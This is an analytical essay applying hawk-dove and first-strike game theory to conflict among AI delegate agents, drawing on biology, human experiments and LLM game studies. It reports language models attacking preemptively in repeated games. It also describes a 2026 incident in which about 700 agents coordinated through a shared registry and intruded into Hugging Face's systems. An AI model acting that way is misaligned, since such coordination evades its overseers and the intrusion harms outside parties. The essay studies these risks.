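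| Payoff to | against attacker | against retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (V − C)/2 | sV + (1 − s)(V − C)/2 |
| Retaliator | −sC + (1 − s)(V − C)/2 | V/2 |

A lone attacker meets only retaliators, and it does better than they do if its payoff exceeds V/2. This happens when

s > C/(V + C),

which is two thirds when V = 2 and C = 4. When s is zero, the game is the one in which no hawk can invade a population of retaliators. The 1973 injury rates of 10% and 90% correspond to values of s of about 0.05 and 0.82, on either side of two thirds. The threshold also depends on the stakes. It falls to one third when V = 4 and C = 2, and rises to 91% when V = 2 and C = 20.

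Now suppose that a share q of the population already attacks. The average payoff of an attacker minus that of a retaliator is

s(V + C)/2 − (1 − q)C/2.

The first term is the benefit of being quick. Compared with holding back, attacking raises an agent's chance of winning a fight by s/2, whoever the opponent is, and winning instead of losing is worth V + C. The second term is the cost of starting a fight with an agent that would have shared the prize, and it shrinks as such agents become rarer. Attacking therefore pays once

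q > 1 − s(V + C)/C.

With V = 2 and C = 4, this gives:

| First-strike success (s) | Chance that the first striker wins | Attacker's payoff against a retaliator | Retaliator's payoff against an attacker | Share of attackers above which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | −0.7 | −1.3 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | −0.25 | −1.75 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | −2.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.8 | −2.8 | 10% |
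| 0.7 | 85% | 1.1 | −3.1 | any share |

At s = 0.5, the tipping point is 25% attackers, with a stable outcome on either side. Below it, attackers die out and everyone ends up with 1. Above it, attackers take over and everyone ends up with −1.

Attacking is the better choice only against another attacker, where striking gets −1 and waiting gets −2.5. Against a retaliator, attacking gets 0.5 and sharing the prize gets 1, so an agent that was sure of meeting a peaceful opponent would hold back. In this sense, attacking can spread through a population because of fear rather than greed. The agents don't have to feel fear for this to happen, because those that wait leave fewer copies when attackers are common.

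Making fights more destructive gives only limited protection against aggression. Raising C raises the tipping point, but never above 1 − s, because a larger C also makes it worse to be the victim. If first strikes succeed 90% of the time, a population in which slightly more than 10% attack will tip toward attacking, however destructive fights are.

### How a population could tip

Attackers do worse than retaliators when they are rare, so ordinary selection can't bring them to the tipping point, but chance can in a small population. Among twelve agents with s = 0.5, a lone attacker does worse than the retaliators, two attackers do equally well, and three do better. If contests make only a small difference to fitness, a single attacker takes over with a probability above 1/12, which is the probability for a newcomer with no advantage.

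Agents that never hit back also make it easier for attackers to invade. Suppose a dove runs away when attacked but still suffers −C if the first strike succeeds. At s = 0.5, attackers can then invade a mixture of doves and retaliators if more than one third are doves, compared with two thirds without a first-strike advantage.

A temporary rise in s could have a lasting effect. If someone discovers a way for one delegate to lock another out of its account, and s jumps to 0.7, attackers spread from any starting share. A security fix that later brings s back to 0.5 doesn't reverse this, because each agent still does best by attacking when the rest do. Even doves can't spread until s falls below (C − V)/(2C), or one quarter, since a dove among attackers averages −sC and the attackers average (V − C)/2. The same fix would have preserved restraint if it had been applied before attackers took over.

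### Fear among agents that reason

Under selection, the tipping point depends on how many agents actually attack. An agent that reasons about its opponent acts on how many it thinks will attack, and its estimate can be wrong. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war through a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of attack adds to the other's. Schelling later illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

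*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) formalizes this reasoning with separate parameters for greed and fear. Two players choose at the same time whether to attack. Attacking lowers a player's payoff by c, an amount only that player knows. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gains μ, which measures greed. A player who holds back and is attacked loses d, which measures fear and is larger than μ. If both hold back, both get zero. Players with c below μ always attack, those with c above d never do, and those in between want to match their opponent's choice.

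Suppose μ = 1, d = 12, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. One player in ten has a cost below 1 and attacks whatever the others do. A player with a cost of 2 would rather have peace, but holding back means a 10% risk of losing 12, which makes attacking the better choice for anyone with a cost below 2.1. So 21% attack. That raises the risk for everyone else, and further rounds of the same reasoning, which can all take place before anyone acts, bring the figure to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%. If d is 6 instead of 12, the process stops at 20%.

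Talk can break the spiral, even when it is free and non-binding. This is surprising, because every player wants the opponent to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that when μ is small there is an equilibrium in which the players with middling costs announce that they are hawks, because they care most about knowing what the opponent will do. Two self-declared hawks then leave each other alone, while a hawk and a dove fight. Two self-declared doves know that neither of them has middling costs. This removes the middle links of the chain, so the peaceable ones can trust each other. Some will be wrong, since the most aggressive players also call themselves doves, so the equilibrium depends on such players being rare.

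### When aggression provokes and when it deters

A threat of attack can make the other side more or less likely to attack. In the hawk-dove game it makes attack less likely, because the more hawks there are, the better it is to be a dove. Economists call actions strategic complements if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes aggression less attractive.

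In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) derive both cases from one game about a disputed territory. Either side can challenge by committing to seize a larger share. If only one side challenges, the other can concede or fight, but if both challenge, they fight. When fighting would do great harm, the game has strategic substitutes, since a player who expects a challenge would rather concede than challenge too. When fighting would do little harm and the challenger has a large advantage in a fight, the game has strategic complements. This second result also assumes that losing territory hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

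In an earlier version of the paper, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) proved that a larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely, up to the point where a challenged player would give up everything. If the whole territory is worth 1 and a challenger wins 70% of fights, raising the cost of conflict makes conflict more likely until the cost reaches 0.3, and less likely after that. At first, a higher cost makes the other side willing to concede more, so a challenger gains more. This doesn't happen in the basic hawk-dove game, because doves already give up the whole prize.

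For AI delegates, much depends on whether the target of an attack has time to yield. Baliga and Sjöström note that their result for high costs assumes a dovish player can always avoid a fight by conceding. If players fear surprise attacks that lead automatically to conflict, a high cost and a large first-mover advantage could make attacks strategic complements. A delegate that threatens to outbid a rival unless the rival withdraws resembles a challenger in their game, whereas one that disables a rival without warning is closer to the attackers in the illustrative model above, where more attackers always make attacking more attractive.

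### What people do

Experiments with people can separate fear from other motives by changing who can attack. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each participant in a pair 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing first cost 100 yen, reduced the other player's payoff by 1,000 yen and disabled the other player's button. Nobody could gain money by pressing, so two players who trusted each other would both have kept 1,500 yen. Nearly half pressed when both buttons worked. When only one player had a working button, 1 participant out of 26 used it. In another comparison in the same study, about 30% attacked.

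Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, point out that the game has two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. It therefore has a tipping point like the one above. If pressing first costs k, being struck costs L, and two attackers are equally fast, attacking pays when the share of attackers exceeds 2k/(L + k). Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, reran the game with less damage and 176 students. The last two columns compare the calculated tipping points with what people did:

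| Experiment | Loss if struck (yen) | Tipping point | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 1,000 | 18% | nearly half |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016, one against one | 400 | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

Given how many others attacked, attacking was on average the profitable choice in 2013 but lost money in 2017. People playing much the same game can therefore end up on either side of the tipping point. The table can't show how attack rates respond to damage alone, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the time allowed.

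The 2016 experiment also had groups of three decide together. Groups facing a single person attacked about twice as often as individuals facing each other. One explanation Mifune and colleagues offer is that the groups wrongly expected a lone opponent to attack out of fear, which would be an example of Schelling's multiplier.

Some of the aggression in these games isn't defensive. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% of participants attacked when both sides could, and 32% attacked when their opponent couldn't. When participants under threat could also press a button that only protected them, 46% chose it and attacks fell to 13%. *War or Peace?* ran the game with American, Chinese and Japanese participants, and most attackers likewise switched to a defensive option when they had one. Giving delegates an easy way to protect themselves might therefore prevent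 many first strikes, if they attack for the same reasons people do.

Players fear each other even more in longer games. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs earn money over many rounds, during which either player could disable the other. Up to 80% of participants struck, though they gained nothing by it, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019). Abbink and colleagues then added weapons, so that a player could safely disable an opponent who had fewer, but a strike between equals ruined both.

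Strikes occurred in 45% of pairs when the players could see each other's weapons, in 70% when one side began with a small lead, and in only 10% when arsenals were hidden. Sixteen of the pairs with hidden arsenals were unequal at some point, and none of those had a strike. In the illustrative model, a player who can see that it is ahead knows that s is 1, while a player who can't see has to allow for a disastrous failure. Strikes also fell from 70% to 27% of pairs when players who started out unequal could trade, bargaining over extra money in each round.

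### Unseen third parties

A potential attacker may also not know who else is watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby, but can never rule out others. Unseen agents might attack it, help it or attack the agent it has found, possibly in response to whether it attacks.

In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it at every later step. With two later steps and no outsider acting, the agent survives an expected 2.63 steps if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam proves that if the agent puts the probability of an outsider acting at 44.5% or less, striking is still the better choice whatever else the agent believes. The limit falls to 39.8% with six later steps and 3.9% with two hundred. Above the limit, some beliefs about the outsiders favour another course,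 such as the belief that they would punish a striker and protect an agent that held back.

This weakens arguments for striking first that consider only two parties, and most delegates would work among many others. It doesn't prove that restraint is better, because the limit is below one half for every course of action, including doing nothing, unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it.

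### What language models do

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, put language models into a repeated game of this general kind. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked, or after ten periods if no one did, but in the basic version the agents did not know how many periods there would be. Chupilkin gave them a ranking of outcomes instead of numerical payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes were: attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

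Chupilkin compared this baseline with three variants. One had three agents, one told the two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them send each other public messages. Each of four models played 20 games per version against copies of itself, for a total of 80 games per version. The shares of games that ended in war were:

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
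|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Behavior varies as much between models as between versions of the game. GPT-5 attacked in nearly every game, whereas Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, kept the peace in all of its baseline games. Yet Sonnet went to war every time it knew when the game would end. A known end undermines restraint because neither side has a future to protect in the last period, so both should attack then. That removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and the same logic applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Several models gave this argument in their stated reasoning, and 60 of the 80 wars in the version with a known end began in the first period.

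Adding a third agent raises the chance of war simply because one more agent could start it, but individual agents also became more aggressive. In the baseline, 79 of 160 agents (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent games. With messages, only 26% of agents attacked, and most of the remaining wars had a single attacker. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's argument that talk can reduce mutual fear, though the models mostly promised peace instead of declaring themselves hawks or doves.

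Some of the reasoning was explicitly defensive. In one game, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin classified 28% of the baseline reasoning entries as precautionary or preemptive and 51% as attempts to cooperate. These percentages are a poor guide to how often each motive decided a game, because a peaceful game produced twenty entries and a game with war in the first period produced only two.

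The experiment also cannot show that fear caused the attacks. Its outcomes are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so attacking is better in any single period whether or not the opponent attacks. Greed and fear are therefore both reasons to attack, as they are in the illustrative model when s is above two thirds. A test of fear alone would need to rank mutual restraint above a successful attack. Payoffs also affect how language models behave in other settings. *GT-HarmBench (2026)* tested 15 models on high-stakes scenarios and found that both sides cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas but in 77% of games of Chicken, where mutual defection is catastrophic.

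Chupilkin's results also show behaviour rather than selection, because no model became more or less common based on how well it did. Behaviour under a prompt can differ greatly from what selection would produce. *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* compares the two in a game about racing to develop AI. An evolutionary model predicted unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at low, medium and high private risk. A Qwen language model given the same game as a story about technology never played unsafe at any level of risk. With other stories, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third.

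How selection would act on Chupilkin's four models depends on games between different models, which the experiment did not include. In the baseline, two copies of Sonnet did well together, with both showing restraint for ten periods, while two copies of GPT-5 usually ended the game at once. But if a Sonnet agent that opens peacefully meets a GPT-5 agent that attacks in the first period, Sonnet gets the worst outcome and GPT-5 the best. Sonnet's restraint could then spread only if Sonnet agents met each other often enough to make up for those losses.

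## Are agents more belligerent when there are few competitors?

An agent can get ahead of its rivals by gaining something or by making them lose something. In a large population only the first method works, because harming one opponent barely changes the average that the agent has to beat. When there are few competitors, the same harm lowers the average noticeably, so selection can favour spite, which means accepting a loss to impose a larger one on a rival.

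When four hawks each fight the other three, with V = 2 and C = 4, each averages −1. In a large population of hawks, one that became a dove would get 0 and do better than the rest. If one of the four became a dove, it would also get 0, but each remaining hawk would get −1 against each of the other two hawks and 2 against the dove, which also averages 0. The switch would raise everyone's average payoff by 1, so it would give the dove no advantage. With only three competitors in total, the two hawks would average 0.5 each, more than the dove's 0.

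### Schaffer's criterion

Maynard Smith's first condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy compares what a newcomer gets against incumbents with what incumbents get against each other. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, also counted the incumbents' meetings with the newcomer. If there are n competitors and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a single newcomer playing μ cannot invade a population playing σ when

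π(μ | σ) ≤ [(n − 2) π(σ | σ) + π(σ | μ)]/(n − 1).

Each incumbent has n − 1 possible opponents, one of which is the newcomer, while the newcomer meets only incumbents. As n grows, the weight of the last term on the right approaches zero and the condition approaches Maynard Smith's, π(μ | σ) ≤ π(σ | σ).

Rearranging the inequality shows where the spite comes from. The newcomer with the best chance is the one that maximises

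π(μ | σ) − π(σ | μ)/(n − 1),

so costing an opponent n − 1 units is worth as much as earning one. With two competitors, only the difference between them counts. With 101, harm to an opponent has a weight of one hundredth.

Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, quotes Schaffer's conclusion that in the hawk-dove game, the smaller the population, the more often its members play hawk. Solving the stability condition gives a hawk rate of (V/C) × n/(n − 2), up to a maximum of 1, where V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of fighting and n is the population size. With V = 2 and C = 4, four competitors always play hawk, while members of a large population do so half the time. The gap shrinks if C is raised to 20, when four competitors play hawk 20% of the time and members of a large population 10%.

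Retaliators hold up better than doves. An ordinary fight costs both sides the same, and a lone hawk among retaliators needs its opponents to lose more than it does. It therefore falls behind whenever there are more than two competitors. This protection weakens if the side that attacks first has an advantage. In the illustrative first-strike model from the previous section, applying Schaffer's condition lowers the success rate at which a lone attacker does better than the retaliators around it from C/(V + C) to

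s > [(n − 2)/n] × C/(V + C).

| Competitors (n) | Stable rate of hawk play | First-strike success above which a lone attacker beats retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 53% |
| 100 | 51% | 65% |
| Very many | 50% | 67% |

At s = 0.5, an attacker among three retaliators averages 0.5, whereas it would have averaged 1 by holding back. But a retaliator gets 1 from each of the other two and −2.5 from the attacker, an average of −0.17, so the attacker still scores higher than the retaliators.

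### Refusing a peaceful share

Players in the hawk-dove game can't negotiate. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) studies players who can settle, and is meant to apply to small groups of neighbouring states. The model pairs n players at random and offers each pair a fixed division of a prize worth 1. Each player accepts or refuses, and every refusal makes a fight more likely. In a fight, each side chooses how much to spend and can't recover what it spends. If a player of relative strength b spends x and its opponent, of strength 1 − b, spends y, the player wins the whole prize with probability bx/[bx + (1 − b)y].

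A player that maximises its own payoff spends b(1 − b), and its opponent spends the same amount. The player then wins with probability b, so its average payoff is b − b(1 − b) = b². It should therefore refuse any share below b² and accept any share above it.

Konrad and Morath then applied Schaffer's criterion to find the behaviour that selection would stabilise. Selected players spend n/(n − 1) times as much on a fight, because spending lowers the rival's chance of winning as well as raising their own. They also refuse any share below

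b(1 + (n − 2)b)/(n − 1),

which is always more than b². For players of equal strength, b = 0.5, the results are:

| Players (n) | Smallest share a selected player accepts | What each side gets on average from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.247 |
| Players maximising their own payoff | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The extra spending makes fights less rewarding, yet selected players are more willing to fight. Suppose one of four players can get 0.3 peacefully while its opponent gets 0.7. Fighting leaves each with 0.167, so the player loses 0.133 and its opponent loses 0.533. The sacrifice is worthwhile if the opponent loses more than three (n − 1) times as much as the player, and here it loses four times as much.

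Equally strong players still accept an equal split however many players there are, but selection narrows the range of bargains they accept. Players maximising their own payoff can settle on any division between 25–75 and 75–25. Four players shaped by selection accept divisions between about 33–67 and 67–33, and two accept only an equal split.

A stronger player may reject an equal split. With b = 2/3 and n = 4, it demands at least 0.519, although fighting would give it only 0.370. If it maximised its own payoff, it would accept anything above 0.444. When it refuses half the prize, it loses 0.130 and its weaker opponent loses 0.463. Each side spends 0.296 on the fight, compared with 0.222 if both maximised their own payoffs, and together they use up nearly 60% of the prize. With six players, the stronger side's threshold falls to 0.489, so it accepts an equal split. Peace is also possible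 with four players if the division reflects strength, since the weaker side accepts anything above 0.185. Konrad and Morath conclude that an imbalance of power doesn't by itself make war more likely.

The published version, *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015), cites two laboratory experiments in support. In one, by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, players with 60% of the fighting strength often rejected an equal split, even though this left them significantly worse off. In the other, equally strong players rejected 30% of a prize and fought, which left each side with about 12% on average. These results show that people make such sacrifices, but they are weaker evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because the players were not under selection and a dislike of unfair offers could explain the second result just as well. The first result also fits the model only if the players cared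 about nobody except their opponent, because under Konrad and Morath's formula, a side with 60% of the strength refuses an equal split when n is 2 but accepts it when n is 4.

### Who counts as a competitor

The relevant n is the number of agents whose success is compared in selection, which can be much larger than the number that ever meet. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) separates these two numbers for firms that choose how much to produce and imitate the most profitable firms. Overproducing reduces a firm's own profit, but it also lowers the price, which can reduce its direct rivals' profits even more.

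Suppose there are four firms in each market and a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1%. If firms compare themselves only with rivals in their own market, overproduction drives the price down to cost. With two such markets in the comparison, the margin over cost is 14% of the price. With 25 markets it is 24%, close to the 25% that firms would earn if each simply maximised its own profit. (Customers benefit from this kind of spite, unlike the kind that destroys things.)

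Biologists make a similar point about local competition. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) find in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that harming others is most advantageous in small populations, or in small groups whose members compete with each other for places in the next generation. They object to calling this spite, because the harm frees up places for the attacker's own offspring. In the terms used here, the attacker loses payoff but gains fitness. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) found that earlier models in which spite evolved often relied on an unstated assumption of local competition.

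None of this work is about AI delegates, so applying it to them is inference. If billions of delegates each had their own instructions, and owners copied instructions from the whole population, the population size n would be in the billions, and harming one rival would do almost nothing for an agent's relative standing. But if two trading agents are the only candidates for a firm's next budget, n is two, however many other trading agents exist.

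The value of n is harder to determine when a few vendors supply everybody. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Schaffer's correction assumes that a newcomer never meets its own kind, but copies of one vendor's model will meet all the time. A market with four vendors therefore can't simply be treated as n = 4, for which the table above predicts constant aggression in the running example.

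Suppose there are four vendors of equal size, three selling hawks and one selling doves. If delegates meet at random, both types meet a dove a quarter of the time, so doves average 0.25 and hawks average −0.25. The doves do better, as they would in any large population with 75% hawks. If copies of the same model never fought each other, doves and hawks would average the same, as in the example with four individual agents. A small number of vendors therefore brings back Schaffer's effect only if their models don't fight their own copies. Fighting only other vendors' models is also close to what Patel and colleagues consider true spite, which requires an actor to aim its harm at those least related to it.

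When there are few vendors, a single update can also change a large part of the population at once. In the first-strike model with s = 0.5, one of three equal vendors could push a population of retaliators past the 25% tipping point with a single, more aggressive release.

### When ranking has the same effect

A developer can recreate the effect of a small population inside a large one by how they choose which agents to keep. Suppose a million agents compete in random groups of four, and the developer copies the best performers from each group. Each agent then competes with only three others to be copied, and harming one of them improves its chances as much as it would in a population of four. If the developer instead ranked all million agents on a single leaderboard, harming an opponent would move an agent up by at most one place. Keeping only the top performers therefore rewards spite when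 agents are ranked against the same opponents they fight.

The extreme case is head-to-head selection, which *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models. The population is infinite, but whether one agent replaces another depends partly on which of them did better in their own contest. Let α be the weight of that comparison, from 0 to 1. The stable share of hawks is (V/C)(1 + α)/(1 − α), and doves disappear once α reaches (C − V)/(C + V), or one third when V = 2 and C = 4. Setting α to 1/(n − 1) gives exactly the hawk rate for n competitors, so a weight of one third is equivalent to a population of four.

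Morgan and Steiglitz also simulated 1,000 agents with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6. About 667 were hawks when α was 0, 815 when it was 0.1, and all 1,000 when it was 0.2. Hawks do well under this rule because a hawk never does worse on average than its opponent. In the running example, a hawk gets 2 when it meets a dove and the dove gets 0, while two hawks that meet get the same average payoff as each other, however much damage they do.

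Tournaments that keep the winner of each match would select AI agents in this way. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, warn that choosing the highest-scoring agent in a shared environment rewards harming the others, and they suggest selecting on absolute performance instead. That would remove the reward for lowering rivals' scores, but agents would still have ordinary reasons to fight, such as a prize that outweighs the harm from losing.

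Ranking can also favour hawks without any spite, because their payoffs vary more than those of doves. Suppose a large population is half hawks and half doves, with V = 2 and C = 4, and each agent has one contest. Hawks and doves both average 0.5, but three quarters of the hawks score 2 and the rest score −4, while half the doves score 1 and half score 0. The top third and the bottom tenth are therefore all hawks, so selection favours hawks if a developer keeps only the top third, and doves if the developer removes only the bottom tenth. Letting each agent play many contests before ranking would reduce this effect, since luck would average out.

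*Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (Morsky and Bauch, 2017) found the same pattern in simulations of 2,500 agents on a grid. Each agent took its next strategy from the top performers among itself and its four neighbours. In hawk-dove games, copying only the best performer favoured hawks, and excluding only the worst performer favoured doves. Both rules generally left more cooperation than a softer rule, under which an agent's chance of copying a neighbour rose with that neighbour's payoff. So stricter selection doesn't always produce more aggression.

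### Why the effect may be weak in practice

Under Schaffer's criterion, a newcomer succeeds if it beats the average of everyone else. People choosing a delegate may look at the best performer instead. In the four-player example above, the player that refuses 0.3 and the opponent it fights both get 0.167. If the other two players share their prize peacefully, they average 0.5. Fighting improves the refuser's position relative to the average, but an owner choosing a delegate to copy would pick one of the two that did not fight.

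Ireland makes a related objection with two pairs of players. A newcomer ends up with −1 and its opponent with −10, while the other pair get 2 each. The newcomer beats the others' average of −2, so it can spread under Schaffer's criterion. Ireland doubts that two profitable players would imitate a bankrupt one, and proposes counting only newcomers that at least break even. This restriction seems sensible under market pressure. It may be less suitable under survival pressure, because a badly damaged agent may still take over what its destroyed rival leaves behind.

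The rules of conflict also matter, and Konrad and Morath don't claim that their equilibrium is the only one. If a fight starts only when both sides refuse the proposed division, a population that accepts every division can also be stable, because one side can't start a fight alone. If one refusal is always enough to start a fight, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone fights every time.

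Their players also can't choose whom they face. The blog post *Competition cuts spite* argues that people with many alternatives avoid partners who would mistreat them, which leaves spiteful people with fewer victims. By this argument too, a market with few competitors would contain more spite, but the remedy would be to let clients switch partners. A larger comparison group wouldn't help clients who couldn't switch.

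*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as largely unanswered the question of whether selection on relative performance makes AI agents more prone to conflict than selection on absolute performance. An experiment would have to run many small populations, because Schaffer's criterion leaves out chance, which matters most in the smallest populations.

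## Does it matter that an AI agent can be copied and restored?

Owners and developers can copy an AI agent, restore it after a fatal fight and change its temperament overnight, none of which is possible with a stag. Copying affects which dispositions meet, restoration affects how much an agent loses when it is defeated, and an update can change thousands of agents at once. The formulas below are mathematical results about simple models, and applying them to software is an inference.

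### When copies meet copies

Suppose 20% of each delegate's contests are against a copy of itself and the other 80% against delegates drawn at random. If half the population are hawks, a hawk meets another hawk in 60% of its contests, while a dove meets a hawk in 40%. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, measure assortment, r, by this kind of difference, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the hawk averages 0.6(−1) + 0.4(2) = 0.2 and the dove averages 0.6(1) = 0.6, so hawks become rarer.

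For any share of hawks h, the hawk's average payoff minus the dove's is

(1 − r)(V − Ch)/2 − rC/2.

The first term is the usual difference between hawks and doves, scaled down to the contests with random opponents. The second is what hawks lose by fighting their own copies while doves share with theirs. The two cancel when

h = V/C − r/(1 − r).

An r of 0.2 therefore halves the share of hawks from 50% to 25% and raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. Hawks disappear once r reaches V/(V + C), which is one third here. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012) give the same threshold in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* and credit it to Alan Grafen's 1979 analysis of hawk-dove games between relatives.

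Assortment also protects retaliators. Without it, hawks can invade a mixture of doves and retaliators once more than 67% are doves. The limit becomes C/[(1 − r)(V + C)], which is 83% when r is 0.2, because the first few hawks waste a fifth of their contests fighting each other. (The first-strike success that a lone attacker needs among retaliators rises by the same amount.)

Copies produce assortment only if they meet each other more often than outsiders meet them, perhaps because one firm runs them on the same machine. Even if one vendor supplies 60% of all delegates, r is zero when contests are random, because that vendor's agents and everyone else's both meet its copies 60% of the time.

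Baker and colleagues also warn that relatives may compete with each other to reproduce, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose each firm runs exactly 100 agents, whatever they earn. A firm of doves then earns more than a firm of hawks but can't add more doves, so the doves' success with each other doesn't make doves more common.

### Why relatives have two formulas

The formula above applies when each agent is always a hawk or always a dove. If every agent instead attacks at random with some probability, the stable probability is

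[(1 − r)/(1 + r)] × V/C.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, derive this version. The two formulas agree only when r is zero:

| Assortment (r) | Stable share of pure hawks | Stable rate of attack by randomisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 17% |

Two copies of a pure hawk, which always attacks, fight whenever they meet, but two randomisers that each attack 10% of the time fight in only 1% of their contests, because a fight requires both to attack. When attacks are rare, an agent's copies lose very little by fighting each other, while each attack on a dove, which never attacks, still wins the whole prize. Selection therefore never completely removes aggression from randomisers unless they meet only their own copies.

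Biologists took some time to sort this out. The usual method was to calculate "inclusive fitness", an animal's own payoff plus r times its relative's. In hawk-dove, this gives the randomisers' formula in both cases, which is wrong for pure hawks and doves. According to Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Grafen traced the error to the fact that an individual is "more likely to play against his own strategy" than random matching would imply. W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted this in 1979 and adopted Grafen's measure, which they called personal fitness. For an agent playing x among relatives that play y, it is

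rπ(x | x) + (1 − r)π(x | y).

Inclusive fitness counts what an agent does for its relatives, whereas personal fitness counts what relatives with the same disposition do for it. Okasha and Martens show that the two measures favour the same behaviour if each side's action has a fixed effect on the other. The hawk-dove game doesn't meet this condition, because the effect of an attack depends on whether the other side attacks too.

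Bergstrom points out that Grafen's model can describe asexual clones that make more copies of themselves when they earn more. That fits software better than it fits most animals. But two copies of a program may use the same sequence of random numbers, a case the randomisers' formula leaves out. If they always make the same choice when they meet, every attack between them leads to a fight, and the stable rate of attack is again V/C − r/(1 − r).

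### Peace among copies, aggression towards others

The delegates so far could not tell copies from strangers. If they can, through a shared signature or a familiar writing style, selection favours sharing with copies and treating everyone else as in the ordinary game. With many lineages, the stable rate of attack on strangers is then V/C, or 50%. When a fifth of all contests are between copies, the average payoff is 0.2(1) + 0.8(0.5) = 0.6, compared with 0.8 for pure hawks and doves that can't recognise their copies. Recognition therefore stops copies from fighting each other but leaves the population worse off. With only a few lineages, spite can raise the rate of attack on strangers above V/C.

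*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident that partly fits this pattern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed about 1,200 AI agents in separate computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. The agents found a software registry they could all reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents helped others with no benefit to themselves, while some refused or held back. Agents cooperated with each other and attacked an outsider, but the incident isn't evidence that selection produced either behavior, and the outsider was a company rather than a competing lineage.

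### What backups do to the cost of losing

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) defines the cost of losing, C, as what an animal can expect if it retreats minus what it can expect if it fights and loses. A backup improves what a delegate can expect if it fights and loses, and so lowers C.

Suppose a population of delegates contains only hawks and doves. A delegate's future work is worth 4, the prize is worth 2, and losing a fight destroys the delegate.

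| Share of its future a destroyed delegate recovers | C | Stable share of hawks | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 3 | 67% | 0.33 |
| Half | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Fighting does the most damage overall when backups save half of what a fight would otherwise destroy. At that point every delegate is a hawk, and each fight still destroys as much as the prize is worth. Better backups don't reduce the fighting, but the delegates lose less in each fight, until they lose nothing. Fights may still harm bystanders, whose losses aren't in the table.

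Backups also weaken retaliation as a deterrent. A lone hawk among retaliators scores C/2 less per contest than they do. This gap is 2 without backups but only 0.1 when backups recover 95% of the loss. A slight advantage from striking first would outweigh a gap of 0.1.

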